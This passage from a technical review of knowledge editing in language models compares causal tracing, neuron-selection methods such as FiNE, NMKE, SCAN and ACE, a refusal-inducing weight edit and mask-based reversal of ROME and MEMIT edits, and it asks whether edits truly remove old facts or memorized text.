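| Editing problem | Goal | Most that tracing added to explained variation |
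|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the noisy prompt produced | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from fact forcing, a task with little practical use that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble causal tracing. Even there, tracing explained only about 9% of the variation that the layer had left unexplained. The results were similar with another set of facts, with GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero. They were also similar for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so the weak relationship isn't just due to facts being spread out.

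This kind of erasure only requires "Spain" to become unlikely, so an edit can succeed by adding a vector that makes that word less likely, without changing whatever produced the answer. The result for erasure is still the most surprising, since you would expect removing something to depend on where it is.

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

An edit to a layer, like an insertion through a single neuron, only has to outweigh the old answer. If layers 16 to 20 contribute 5 to the margin of "Seattle" over "Paris", an edit at layer 6 that contributes 8 to "Paris" will make "Paris" win by 3, as long as the layers in between don't cancel it, even though the stored fact is still there. Hase and colleagues propose this explanation and summarize it as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

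An example from Benz and colleagues fits this account, though it covers only one fact. They read the most likely tokens from the residual stream at each layer as a model completed "Elon Musk was born in". Tokens related to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit that changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

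The choice of layer can still matter for reasons unrelated to where a fact is stored. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much of an added vector's direction survives to the output in a 12-layer model. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, while one added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths.

Many editing methods still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026) picks the run of adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model it edits. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) also used tracing to choose layers 3–10 of Gemma-2-2B, but compared eight ranges of layers by making the same 1,000 edits in each. Comparing edits directly is safer, because tracing and edit success agree in some models but not in others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation between the two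 across layers in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. It was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working beyond the layers that tracing picked.

### Does a successful edit locate anything?

Researchers often reason in the other direction: when an edit at some site changes a behavior as expected, they infer that the site is responsible for the behavior. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama-7B trained to follow instructions. They edited attention heads, of which the model has 1,024.

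They first repeated an earlier experiment, which used probes to find the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at each of these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that the heads chosen by the probes control truthfulness.

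But the vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe probably also got a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The edits to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as an edit trained across all the heads, and so did the edits to the 16 random ones. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these also matched the edit across all the heads, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

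Each single-head edit added its vector through one head, but its strength at each token depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so the edits were less constrained than "single-head" suggests. The experiment also dealt with a general behavior rather than a fact. Still, a site where an edit works may be no better than one picked at random, so anyone who claims to have located something by editing it needs to test other sites with equally well-optimized edits.

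### Choosing the site by mechanism

Hase and colleagues concluded that a better understanding of how a model works may not always reveal how to change it. Niu and colleagues agree with their tracing findings but object to this conclusion. They found that Meng and colleagues' division of labor, with MLP layers in the middle and attention near the end, doesn't appear in many traces of individual facts, and that it disappears when the model has to choose the right form of a word. They think the problem is an incomplete picture of the model, and they predict that studying whole circuits, including attention, will lead to better control. They didn't demonstrate an edit made this way.

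Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, provide better support for using a fact's location to guide edits. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, since training only the parts it selected often worked no better than training the whole model. When a model names an athlete's sport, some MLP layers first add the sport to the residual stream (lookup), and other parts then turn it into an answer (extraction). They argue that methods like causal tracing, which rank parts by their effect on the output, tend to pick the extraction stage. This is the wrong stage to edit because the original sport remains in the residual stream, where a different kind of question may still retrieve it.

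To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They trained only those layers to make the model name a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, and compared the results with those of editing the same number of weights chosen by other methods. They averaged the results over Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

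The edited models had learned the new answers as completions of a sentence, so the researchers also tested them with multiple-choice questions. Edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits at any other site. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten sports in models edited at sites chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% in models edited at the lookup layers.

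The advantage was smaller in other tests. Most sites did about equally well when the goal was to change every athlete in a sport. For more varied facts, the lookup layers were again better on multiple-choice questions, but the retraining test didn't distinguish between the methods because it recovered little from any of them. Probes work best when there are only a few possible answers, so the researchers had to find the lookup layers for these varied facts with a more laborious form of patching.

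These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly tested whether the model gives the new answer on the edited prompt and close variants of it. An edit can pass that test by overriding the old fact, which is possible at many layers. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old fact can come back, which depends much more on whether the edit changed the components the fact comes from.

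### Models with a known storage site

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim that changing specific parameters is an effective way to remove knowledge, and concluded that it is false. But the experiments used ordinary models, and nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so it is hard to tell whether localization fails because it finds the wrong place or because the place doesn't matter.

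Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would store the knowledge. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

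They then used several methods to make the models forget three of the groups, and measured whether each method had changed the right weights. They scored this with an AUROC, which shows how well a method's changes distinguish those weights from the rest; 0.5 means no precision. On email addresses in the smaller model, every existing method scored close to 0.5. The best, SimNPO, which trains the model against the unwanted answers without locating anything first, scored 0.515. It still made the model forget almost as well as an "oracle", a simple method that the researchers had restricted to the correct weights.

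The difference appeared when the researchers tried to recover the forgotten information. They trained the edited models a little further on other people's details, then prompted them 200 times about each forgotten person. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which try to locate knowledge before editing it, leaked many. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, however, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did.

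So location can matter for lasting removal, and existing methods fail to find it. But the three groups' weights made up 15% of those available and were scattered at random, rather than confined to a few neurons. Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such well-defined places.

### From layers to neurons

Tracing has been useful as a general guide to the MLP layers and the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens, but it doesn't help editors choose a layer for a particular fact. Someone who wants to install a new answer should try several ranges of layers on a sample of facts and keep the best one. Someone who wants to remove an answer for good has more reason to look for its source, but should use a method that looks for the lookup stage and not just for a large effect on the output. *Storage Is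 Not Strategy* (2026) similarly treats evidence about location as one input to the choice of what to change in unlearning.

Hase and colleagues didn't test neurons, and their result only partly carries over to them. Overriding works with neurons too. Oskin took a spare neuron in a small model, one that had stored nothing about the association, and gave it new input and output vectors. This raised a chosen token from 578th place to first and increased the model's loss on other text by 0.25%. Getting the token just into the top ten with a rank-one update like ROME's increased that loss about forty times as much.

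But a neuron gives an editor much less freedom than a layer does. ROME can single out the Space Needle in almost any layer because the pattern of activations across thousands of neurons differs from one subject to the next. Changing one neuron's output vector can't alter one subject without altering another that activates the neuron equally, as with the password cracker and the evangelist that share the "John" neuron. The choice of neuron therefore matters more than the choice of layer, unless the editor also rewrites the neuron's input vectors, as Oskin did. The editor needs a neuron that fires on the target and rarely on anything else.

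Attribution doesn't directly measure how well a fact can be edited through a given neuron. Researchers could run a neuron-level version of Hase and colleagues' experiment by editing the same fact through many different neurons. They could then check whether attribution helps predict which edits succeed, beyond what the neurons' activations on the target prompt and on other prompts already predict.

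## How well do edits to selected neurons work?

Several recent methods choose individual neurons and change only their weights. They test the link between neurons and outputs more directly than ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite whole layers. Dai and colleagues' early edits to knowledge neurons made BERT give the new answer about a third of the time, whereas newer methods succeed almost every time on standard tests. It is less clear how much of that success comes from choosing the right neurons.

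### About twenty neurons per fact

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, introduced a method called FiNE. Suppose an editor wants to change the citizenship of the actress Pooja Hegde from India to Terengganu, a Malaysian state. FiNE runs the model on a prompt about her citizenship and scores every neuron at the last token by how strongly it promotes the old answer:

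$$\text{score} = a\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_{\text{India}})$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation and $u_{\text{India}}$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for "India", so the score is the neuron's direct effect on the logit of "India". Computing it needs no gradients.

FiNE keeps the five highest-scoring neurons for each token of the old answer, or about 20 neurons per fact. Gradient descent then finds a vector to add to each of their output vectors. With $P'$ for the edited model's probabilities, it minimizes

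$$-\log P'(\text{new} \mid \text{prompt}) \;+\; D \;-\; 10\,\log\big(1 - P'(\text{new} \mid \text{prompt, new})\big)$$

The first term makes the new answer likely. $D$ measures how far the edited model's predictions at earlier positions in the prompt have moved from the original ones. The last term discourages the model from repeating the answer, as in "Los Angeles Los Angeles". The search stops after 50 steps, or earlier if the new answer reaches a probability of 90%. Twenty output vectors in Llama-2-7B contain about 80,000 weights, while ROME changes 45 million.

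Pan and colleagues tested single edits on a collection of false facts. Their generality test used another name for the subject. Their locality test asked other questions about the same subject, such as how often the Olympic Games take place after an edit to the next host city. Each cell below gives reliability, generality and locality, in percent:

| Edit | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
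| ROME | 99.2 / 74.1 / 37.4 | 98.7 / 72.2 / 49.1 | 99.4 / 74.6 / 41.9 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 / 56.5 / 53.2 | 98.0 / 76.2 / 45.0 | 99.1 / 72.6 / 39.5 |
| FiNE | 99.8 / 90.6 / 84.2 | 99.9 / 89.8 / 92.6 | 100 / 89.6 / 90.5 |
| FiNE with random neurons | 85.6 / 60.8 / 85.0 | 98.9 / 73.9 / 89.4 | 100 / 79.0 / 84.1 |

FiNE's biggest advantage over ROME and MEMIT is locality. In one example, the researchers edited Llama-2-7B to change the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher. After the ROME edit, the model also output the Czech Republic as her birthplace, whereas after the FiNE edit it still output Seattle.

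### Random neurons also work

For the last row of the table, Pan and colleagues kept FiNE's optimization but replaced the chosen neurons with random ones. Every edit still succeeded in Llama-3-8B, and 85.6% succeeded in GPT-J, the model where random neurons worked least well. Hase and colleagues found something similar for layers. In both cases, an edit could install a new answer at a site that had contributed little to the old one.

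Editing random neurons also gave much better locality than ROME, and in GPT-J it gave slightly better locality than editing the chosen neurons. So most of FiNE's advantage in locality must come from something other than the choice of neurons, perhaps from changing so few of them. The choice matters more for generality, which was 11 to 30 percentage points higher with the chosen neurons.

The random neurons were at a disadvantage because many of them are barely active on the prompt. If one neuron has an activation of 2 and another has 0.1, the second needs an added vector 20 times as long to have the same effect, and that vector will disrupt the model's output more wherever the neuron is strongly active. If edits to equally active neurons that promote something else generalized just as well, FiNE would be selecting neurons for their activity, not for any link to the fact.

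The choice of layer also mattered. When Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to a single layer of Llama-2-7B, reliability was at least 99% in all five layers they tried, but generality ranged from 73.7% in layer 5 to 87.3% in layer 20. FiNE normally excludes the last three layers, which improved locality more than choosing neurons by their scores did. Including those layers lowered locality in Llama-2-7B from 92.6% to 75.5% and made the model's text much more repetitive.

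### The side effects that a test covers

FiNE selects neurons that promote the old answer, so its side effects are most likely on other prompts with that answer. In Llama-3-8B, the top neuron for Pooja Hegde's citizenship promotes "Indian" and "India". It probably also fires on questions about other Indian actresses' citizenship, where the edited neuron would push the model toward the new answer, "Terengganu".

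Pan and colleagues' locality tests would almost never detect effects on other subjects. Only 0.9% of the locality prompts in their main collection are about a different subject, and only 0.1% and 0.0% in their two other collections. Nearly all the prompts contain a different question about the same subject, which is where ROME is weakest, because its update responds to the pattern of activations for the subject. When Meng and colleagues tested ROME on similar subjects instead, it did little harm. A fair comparison would need both kinds of prompt.

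### Thousands of edits in a row

A model in use would need many edits over time, and small side effects add up. If each edit changed a random 0.1% of unrelated answers, only 37% of those answers would be untouched after 1,000 edits, and 14% after 2,000.

In 2025, Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, presented a method called NMKE for this situation. It builds on AlphaEdit, which rewrites whole layers but tries to avoid directions that would disturb existing knowledge. NMKE first scores each neuron by how much the answer $y$ gains when the neuron's contribution to the residual stream $x$ is amplified by a factor $\lambda$, such as 10:

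$$\text{score} = \log p(y \mid x + \lambda\, a\, w_{\text{out}}) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

NMKE selects neurons that score above zero on many of the prompts for an edit ("knowledge-general") and neurons that score very high on at least one ("knowledge-specific"). It then computes AlphaEdit's update and applies it only to those neurons. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NMKE edits five layers and selects between 6,072 and 7,320 of the 14,336 neurons in each, or about half. This is roughly 1,500 times as many neurons as FiNE changes.

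Liu, Sun and colleagues made up to 5,000 edits one after another. Locality on ZsRE, a standard collection of questions, changed as follows:

| Edits so far | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97% | 86% | 71% | 58% | 14% | 6% |
| NMKE | 95% | 86% | 82% | 77% | 74% | 71% |

AlphaEdit's damage accelerated, from an average loss of about 0.05% of the remaining unrelated answers per edit over the first 1,000 edits to about 0.28% per edit over the next 500. The researchers suggest that AlphaEdit fails because its estimate of which directions are safe stays fixed while the edits gradually change the model. After 1,500 edits, the AlphaEdit model could no longer solve any of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark. The NMKE model still solved 64% after 3,000 edits, but only 40% after 5,000.

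The gap was much smaller in other models. After 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, NMKE's reliability, generality and locality were 90%, 70% and 65%, compared with 89%, 72% and 62% for AlphaEdit. In Qwen2.5-7B, reliability was 96% for NMKE and 92% for AlphaEdit. So NMKE's large advantage in Llama-3 comes mainly from avoiding a collapse that didn't happen in the other two models.

Liu, Sun and colleagues tested a "soft" version of their method that changed every neuron in proportion to its score, and its locality fell to 19% after 2,000 edits. Two other versions, one using only knowledge-general neurons and one using only knowledge-specific neurons, avoided collapse. They did not compare their selection with a random half of each layer. The results suggest that it is important to leave many neurons unchanged, but not that the choice of neurons matters much.

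Editing only knowledge-general neurons in Llama-3 preserved unrelated answers especially well. This is surprising, because zeroing the top ten neurons with that label in Llama-2-7B cut accuracy on college biology from 37.5% to 4.2% and made the model write stray symbols. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers gave the label to neurons that were active across several exam subjects. It may cover different neurons in the Llama-3 experiment, since NMKE assigns it from the prompts for each edit.

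### Storing edits outside the model

SCAN, which Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, released in March 2026, has "neuron" in its full name but leaves the model's own neurons and weights unchanged. It relies on a transcoder, a second network that imitates an MLP layer using a larger set of rarely active features. SCAN traces which features contributed to the old answer and keeps those that are active at the last token of the subject. It then trains new output vectors for these features. With $z_u$ for the activation of feature $u$, and $f_u$ and $\hat{f}_u$ for its old and new output vectors, SCAN adds this correction to the residual stream:

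$$\sum_u z_u\,(\hat{f}_u - f_u)$$

The correction applies only when a prompt's features overlap enough with the features stored for an edit. On a prompt that matches no stored edit, the model runs exactly as before, which largely explains why 3,000 edits did little harm to its scores on general benchmarks. After 1,000 edits, SCAN's reliability was 100% in all three models tested, and its generality ranged from 87% to 98% on CounterFact, another standard collection.

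These are strong results for an editing system, but they provide little evidence about whether a model's own neurons can be edited. SCAN's locality tests may also miss its most likely side effect, which is applying a correction to other questions about the same subject. The stored features mainly identify the subject, and CounterFact tests locality by changing the subject. A harder test would be to edit a person's native language and then ask the model where that person was born, since that question might match the stored features and trigger the correction by mistake.

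### When one fact depends on another

Changing a fact should also change whatever follows from it. Researchers call these consequences "ripple effects", after the 2024 paper *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* by Roi Cohen and colleagues. The facts in FiNE's main test come from that paper.

FiNE did poorly on ripple effects. On questions whose answers should logically change with the edited fact, Llama-3-8B scored 21.7% before any edit and 22.4% after a FiNE edit. On questions that need a further step of reasoning, the score rose from 22.8% to 38.3%. ROME did no better on either. In Llama-2-7B, putting the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt, without changing any weights, scored 70.2% on logical consequences and 71.2% on reasoning, compared with 28.8% and 41.5% for FiNE. The model can evidently work out many of the consequences when the new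 fact is in the prompt, but a neuron edit mostly fails to trigger that reasoning.

In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this for questions that need two or more steps. One of their examples asks which country Mark Trumbo's sport comes from. The model must recall his sport and then where that sport originated, so an edit to the sport should also change the country.

The editing method ACE uses two kinds of neurons to choose which layers to edit. "Value neurons" directly raise the probability of the answer, and "query neurons" activate value neurons in later layers. A query neuron's score is the dot product of its output vector with a later neuron's input vector. The ACE paper argues that existing methods edit too few of the layers where these neurons are concentrated. ACE adds up the neuron scores in each layer, picks the highest-scoring layers for both kinds, and uses an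 existing method called PMET to edit those layers in full, not just these neurons.

On questions that the unedited models could answer, ACE's average accuracy after editing was 46.5% in GPT-J and 58.2% in Qwen3-8B. Yang and colleagues report gains of 9.4 and 37.5 percentage points over PMET. The gains over the best competing method in each model were smaller, at 7.9 and 29.5 points. When only one fact in the chain changed, MEMIT was more accurate than ACE in GPT-J (64.3% compared with 45.3%).

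Leaving the two highest-ranked value layers unedited lowered ACE's average in Qwen3-8B from 58.2% to 34.7%. This shows that editing those layers helped, but not that the neuron scores picked the best ones, because there was no comparison with other layers. The paper also gives doubtful layer numbers for GPT-J's value neurons, placing them in layers 28 to 30 although the model has only 28 layers, which the paper numbers from 0 to 27.

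### The same fact in words and pictures

An edit can also fail when the same question is asked in a different form. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept both text and images. They asked InstructBLIP about the same people and things in three ways: by name in text alone, with an image and a phrase like "the person in the image", and with both an image and a name. For each version, they identified the 50 neurons that ranked highest on a score like FiNE's.

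The overlap between the neurons for text alone and those for the image alone was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two sets shared only one or two neurons. The overlap between the neurons for the image alone and those for the image with text was 0.930. Adding a name to an image therefore hardly changed which neurons promoted the answer, while removing the image changed nearly all of them.

FiNE edits made with text and an image together were reliable in that form but much less reliable when Fu and colleagues asked in text alone, because the editor had changed neurons that contribute little without an image. Chen and colleagues found the same problem between different phrasings of a question, where the split is almost complete.

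Fu and colleagues' method, DECODE, finds the two sets of neurons separately and edits both, which made the new answers more consistent. It works because the researchers knew in advance which two forms of the question to cover. If a third form relied on other neurons, that form would need another edit.

### Making a model refuse

The best-controlled experiment on selecting neurons concerns a behavior, refusal, instead of a fact. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of choosing which rows of a model's weight matrices to set to zero. Most of the rows that mattered for refusal were the gate or input vectors of MLP neurons, and the others included parts of attention layers. Zeroing either the gate or the input vector makes the neuron's activation zero on every input, which has the same effect as deleting the neuron.

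They began by removing the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important. A good method should find rows that the model can do without. In Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| How the rows were ranked | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation combined | 66 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 830 |
| Average activation | 139,874 |
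| Size of weights and inputs | 360,083 |

Ranking neurons by attribution identified dispensable ones far better than ranking by activation or weight size, and this held broadly across the five models tested. But the neurons were only relatively dispensable, since even with the best ranking, Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 39% on eight standard tasks, compared with about 28% for models damaged by the worse rankings. Ranking by activation performed worse even though it gave nearly the same list whichever sample of text the researchers used, so consistency alone does not show that a ranking is good.

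Next, Eswar and colleagues used attribution to find rows that push a model toward complying with harmful requests but not with similar harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they zeroed the top 2% of rows, or about 27,500. They compared this with zeroing equally many random rows in each of the same layers:

| Requests | Refused after zeroing selected rows | Refused after zeroing random rows |
|---|---|---|
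| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |

The original model refused about 49% of the hate requests, so the random rows made it less likely to refuse. This is good evidence that the choice of rows matters, not just the choice of layers. The selected rows aren't the only ones that work, though. The two attribution methods chose sets that shared only about 6% to 11% of their rows, and both sets made the model refuse.

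The size of the side effects depended on the test. The edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests, and perplexity rose by only 2 to 4. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a tougher test of unnecessary refusals, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the researchers had to remove up to 10% of the rows, and the model could then solve none of the math problems. Eswar and colleagues recommend milder settings for practical use.

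### Comparing the numbers

The next table compares the main results. For the refusal edit, "reliability" is the share of crime requests refused, "generality" is the range of refusal rates for the hate and crime edits on a second benchmark, and "locality" is the share of matched harmless requests that the model didn't refuse.

| Edit | Model | Edits | Test | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
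| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 1 | WikiData, false facts | 99.4% | 74.6% | 41.9% |
| FiNE | Llama-3-8B | 1 | WikiData, false facts | 100% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2,000 | CounterFact | 22% | 13% | 4% |
| NMKE | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2,000 | CounterFact | 98% | 67% | 38% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | CounterFact | 97.7% | 39.6% | 45.9% |
| SCAN | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | CounterFact | 100% | 86.7% | 95.1% |
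| ACE | Qwen3-8B | 1 to 4 per question | MQuAKE-3K | 99.4% | 94.2% | 81.8% |
| Refusal edit | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | Crime requests | 93% | 76–98% | At least 92% |

Only rows from the same paper are directly comparable. For example, Liu, Sun and colleagues measured a generality of 76% for AlphaEdit after 1,000 edits on CounterFact, while Liu, Zhong and colleagues measured 39.6%. The two papers used slightly different versions of Llama and applied the edits in batches of different sizes. Because scores for the same method can differ this much between papers, it is unsafe to rank NMKE and SCAN by their scores in the table.

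Before any edit, Llama-3-8B already scored 23.1% for reliability on FiNE's test, even though the "correct" answers were false. This is probably because of teacher forcing, which includes the wanted answer in the model's input (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). An unedited model given "Republic" will probably predict the "of" in "Republic of Artsakh" and get partial credit.

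Teacher forcing also hides errors in edited models. Suppose a model predicts each token of a three-token answer correctly 90% of the time. Its per-token score is 90%, but it writes the whole answer correctly only about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$), or less if one wrong token makes the next more likely to be wrong. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method was less reliable when the model had to write its own answer than when it was scored with teacher forcing. Jung and colleagues found the same for AlphaEdit.

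ACE's test and the refusal test did require the model to write a response, so their results are closer to ordinary use. FiNE's near-perfect reliability score is probably too high. Its lead over weaker methods may still be real, because *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that the weaker methods' scores fell the most when the model wrote its own answers.

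## Does an edit remove the old output or hide it?

A reliability test shows that an edited model gives the new answer, but not whether the edit removed whatever produced the old answer or only outweighed it. If the edit only outweighed it, the old answer could come back.

If an edit corrects an outdated fact, hiding the old answer is often enough, because nobody has much reason to recover it. But people may try hard to recover a private phone number, a copyrighted passage that the model can recite, or knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm, so hiding these isn't enough. *Position* (2026), a paper on capability control, argues that limiting what a model can do is a separate goal from shaping what it tends to say, because the limits have to hold even when someone tries to get around them.

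Suppose a model completes somebody's phone number correctly with a probability of 90%, and an edit lowers the logit of the right completion by 10. The odds fall from 9 to $9e^{-10}$, or about 0.0004, so the number will almost never appear in an ordinary test. But someone who samples 10,000 completions has a 98% chance of getting it at least once:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0004)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.98$$

If the edit had removed the number, the right completion would be no more likely than other plausible phone numbers.

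### One mask for thousands of edits

ROME and MEMIT edit facts by rewriting the weights of whole MLP layers. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether these edits remove the old fact. They looked for weights in an edited layer that bring back the old answer when set to zero, and checked whether zeroing the same weights also does this for other edits.

The mask $K$ has a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove. Multiplying the edited matrix $\hat{W}$ by $K$ entry by entry gives the masked matrix $\hat{W} \odot K$. In GPT-2 XL, $\hat{W}$ has about 10 million entries.

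The researchers trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits, such as one that makes the model say Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. Each edit had its own edited matrix, but the mask was the same for all of them. With $s$ for the share of weights removed, training minimized

$$\beta D + \max(0,\; s - 0.1) + \max\!\left(0,\; 3 - \log\frac{P(\text{old answer})}{P(\text{new answer})}\right)$$

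$D$ measures how far the masked model's predictions differ from those of the model before editing, and $\beta$ sets how much that difference counts. The second term penalizes removing more than 10% of the weights. The third term becomes zero once the old answer is about 20 times as likely as the new one ($e^3 \approx 20$).

For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once and trained the mask on only the last of the edited layers. They then applied the masks to edits that had not been part of the training, counting an edit as reversed if the old answer became more likely than the new one:

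| Edit | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Perplexity: original → edited → masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 17.8 → 44.5 → 25.7 |
| ROME | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 9.5 → 9.6 → 10.1 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 7.4 → 8.1 → 7.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 17.8 → 17.9 → 19.0 |
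| MEMIT | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 9.5 → 10.8 → 12.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 7.4 → 7.7 → 7.7 |

Without a mask, the edited models preferred the old answer at most 7.2% of the time. With a mask, their top prediction for unseen edits matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

The unseen edits in the table involve the same ten relations as the training edits. On ten new relations, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2-3B.

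The mask doesn't correspond to a set of neurons. In GPT-2 XL, it concentrates on a few of the 1,600 positions in the layer's output, and at one of these it removes 74.6% of the weights. When Holmov and colleagues removed whole blocks of the matrix instead, they had to remove 90% to 100% of it to reverse 90% of the edits. This is expected because ROME changes the output vectors of nearly all the layer's neurons.

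### Is the old fact still there?

Holmov and colleagues conclude that the old facts remain stored and that the edits suppress them by making later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal. The evidence that the facts remain stored is much better than the evidence that excess attention suppresses them.

The mask can't contain the answers for subjects it was never trained on, so those answers have to come from the model. But the mask could have learned to favor common answers. The 3,000 training facts have only 236 different old answers, and the mask's 10 million entries are more than enough to learn which ones are frequent. The new relations are a better test because common answers are less likely to carry over to them.

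If the edit had erased the old fact and the mask had merely broken the edit, the old answer would still beat the new one about half of the time by chance. The 77% in GPT-2 XL is therefore convincing evidence that the old fact survived, while the 59% in Llama is weak evidence. GPT-2 XL may not be able to do much better than 77%, since Meng and colleagues found that even before editing, it preferred the right answer to the false one for only 78.1% of similar subjects.

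Another problem with the Llama results is that the model would hardly ever have written either the right answer or the new one. The right answer had an average probability of 0.0025% before editing, and the new answer had an average of 0.02% after a ROME edit. Both the edits and the reversals therefore mostly changed the order of two very unlikely answers. In GPT-2 XL, the same averages were 4.5% and 87%.

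To test the claim about attention, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer added to an answer's logit in GPT-2 XL and Llama. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55. The contributions of later attention layers also rose sharply, and the mask removed most of that increase.

But an attention layer's contribution depends on how strongly it attends to a token and what it copies from there. Suppose the end of the prompt puts 30% of its attention on the subject, and the vector at the subject would add 0.1 to the new answer's logit if copied in full. The contribution is 0.03. If an edit raises that 0.1 to 4, the contribution becomes 1.2, with attention still at 30%. ROME writes the new answer at the subject's last token, and only attention can carry it from there to the end of the prompt. The jump would therefore occur whether the edit had hidden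 the old fact or replaced it. Holmov and colleagues also cite earlier work that found excessive attention scores on edited names, which is more direct evidence for their explanation.

They also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, and its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They infer that edits need the masked weights, but some edits worked without them, and they didn't test a random mask of the same size. ROME's formula also assumes that every weight is available. To set one position of the layer's output to a chosen value, an editor needs only one unmasked weight from an active neuron, and even the most heavily masked position had about 1,600 left. A method that took the mask into account could probably still insert the new fact.

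ROME and MEMIT seem to leave much of the old fact in place, at least in GPT-2 XL. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that edits work in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. Such edits also may not protect private data, because a mask trained on some edits can recover the old answers that other edits were meant to replace.

### Memorized passages

ROME and MEMIT are designed to install a new answer, so it's perhaps unsurprising that they don't delete the old one. Memorized text gives a cleaner test of deletion because a memorized passage is one fixed sequence of tokens, while a fact can be worded in many ways. If any kind of output depends on a few neurons of its own, memorized text should.

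Chang, Thomason and Jia tested this with two benchmarks in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024). In INJ, they plant a new text in a small set of known weights and check whether a localization method finds those weights. In DEL, they take text that a model memorized during normal training, switch off the neurons that a method identifies, and measure how much of the text the model forgets.

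In the INJ benchmark, the neurons that hold the planted text are known, but planted text may be unusually easy to find. DEL instead uses naturally memorized text, for which the correct neurons are unknown. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that, in these benchmarks, localization could find neurons that contribute to memorization, but removing them often affected other memorized sequences too, so even in this favorable case the neurons were often not specific to one output.

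A passage can also look deleted when most of it remains. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, sampling will reproduce the whole passage 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$). If an edit lowers each probability to 90%, that falls to 0.5% ($0.9^{50}$). But someone who supplies the correct text up to any point will still get the correct next token 90% of the time. A test of deletion should therefore start from many places in the passage, not just from its opening.

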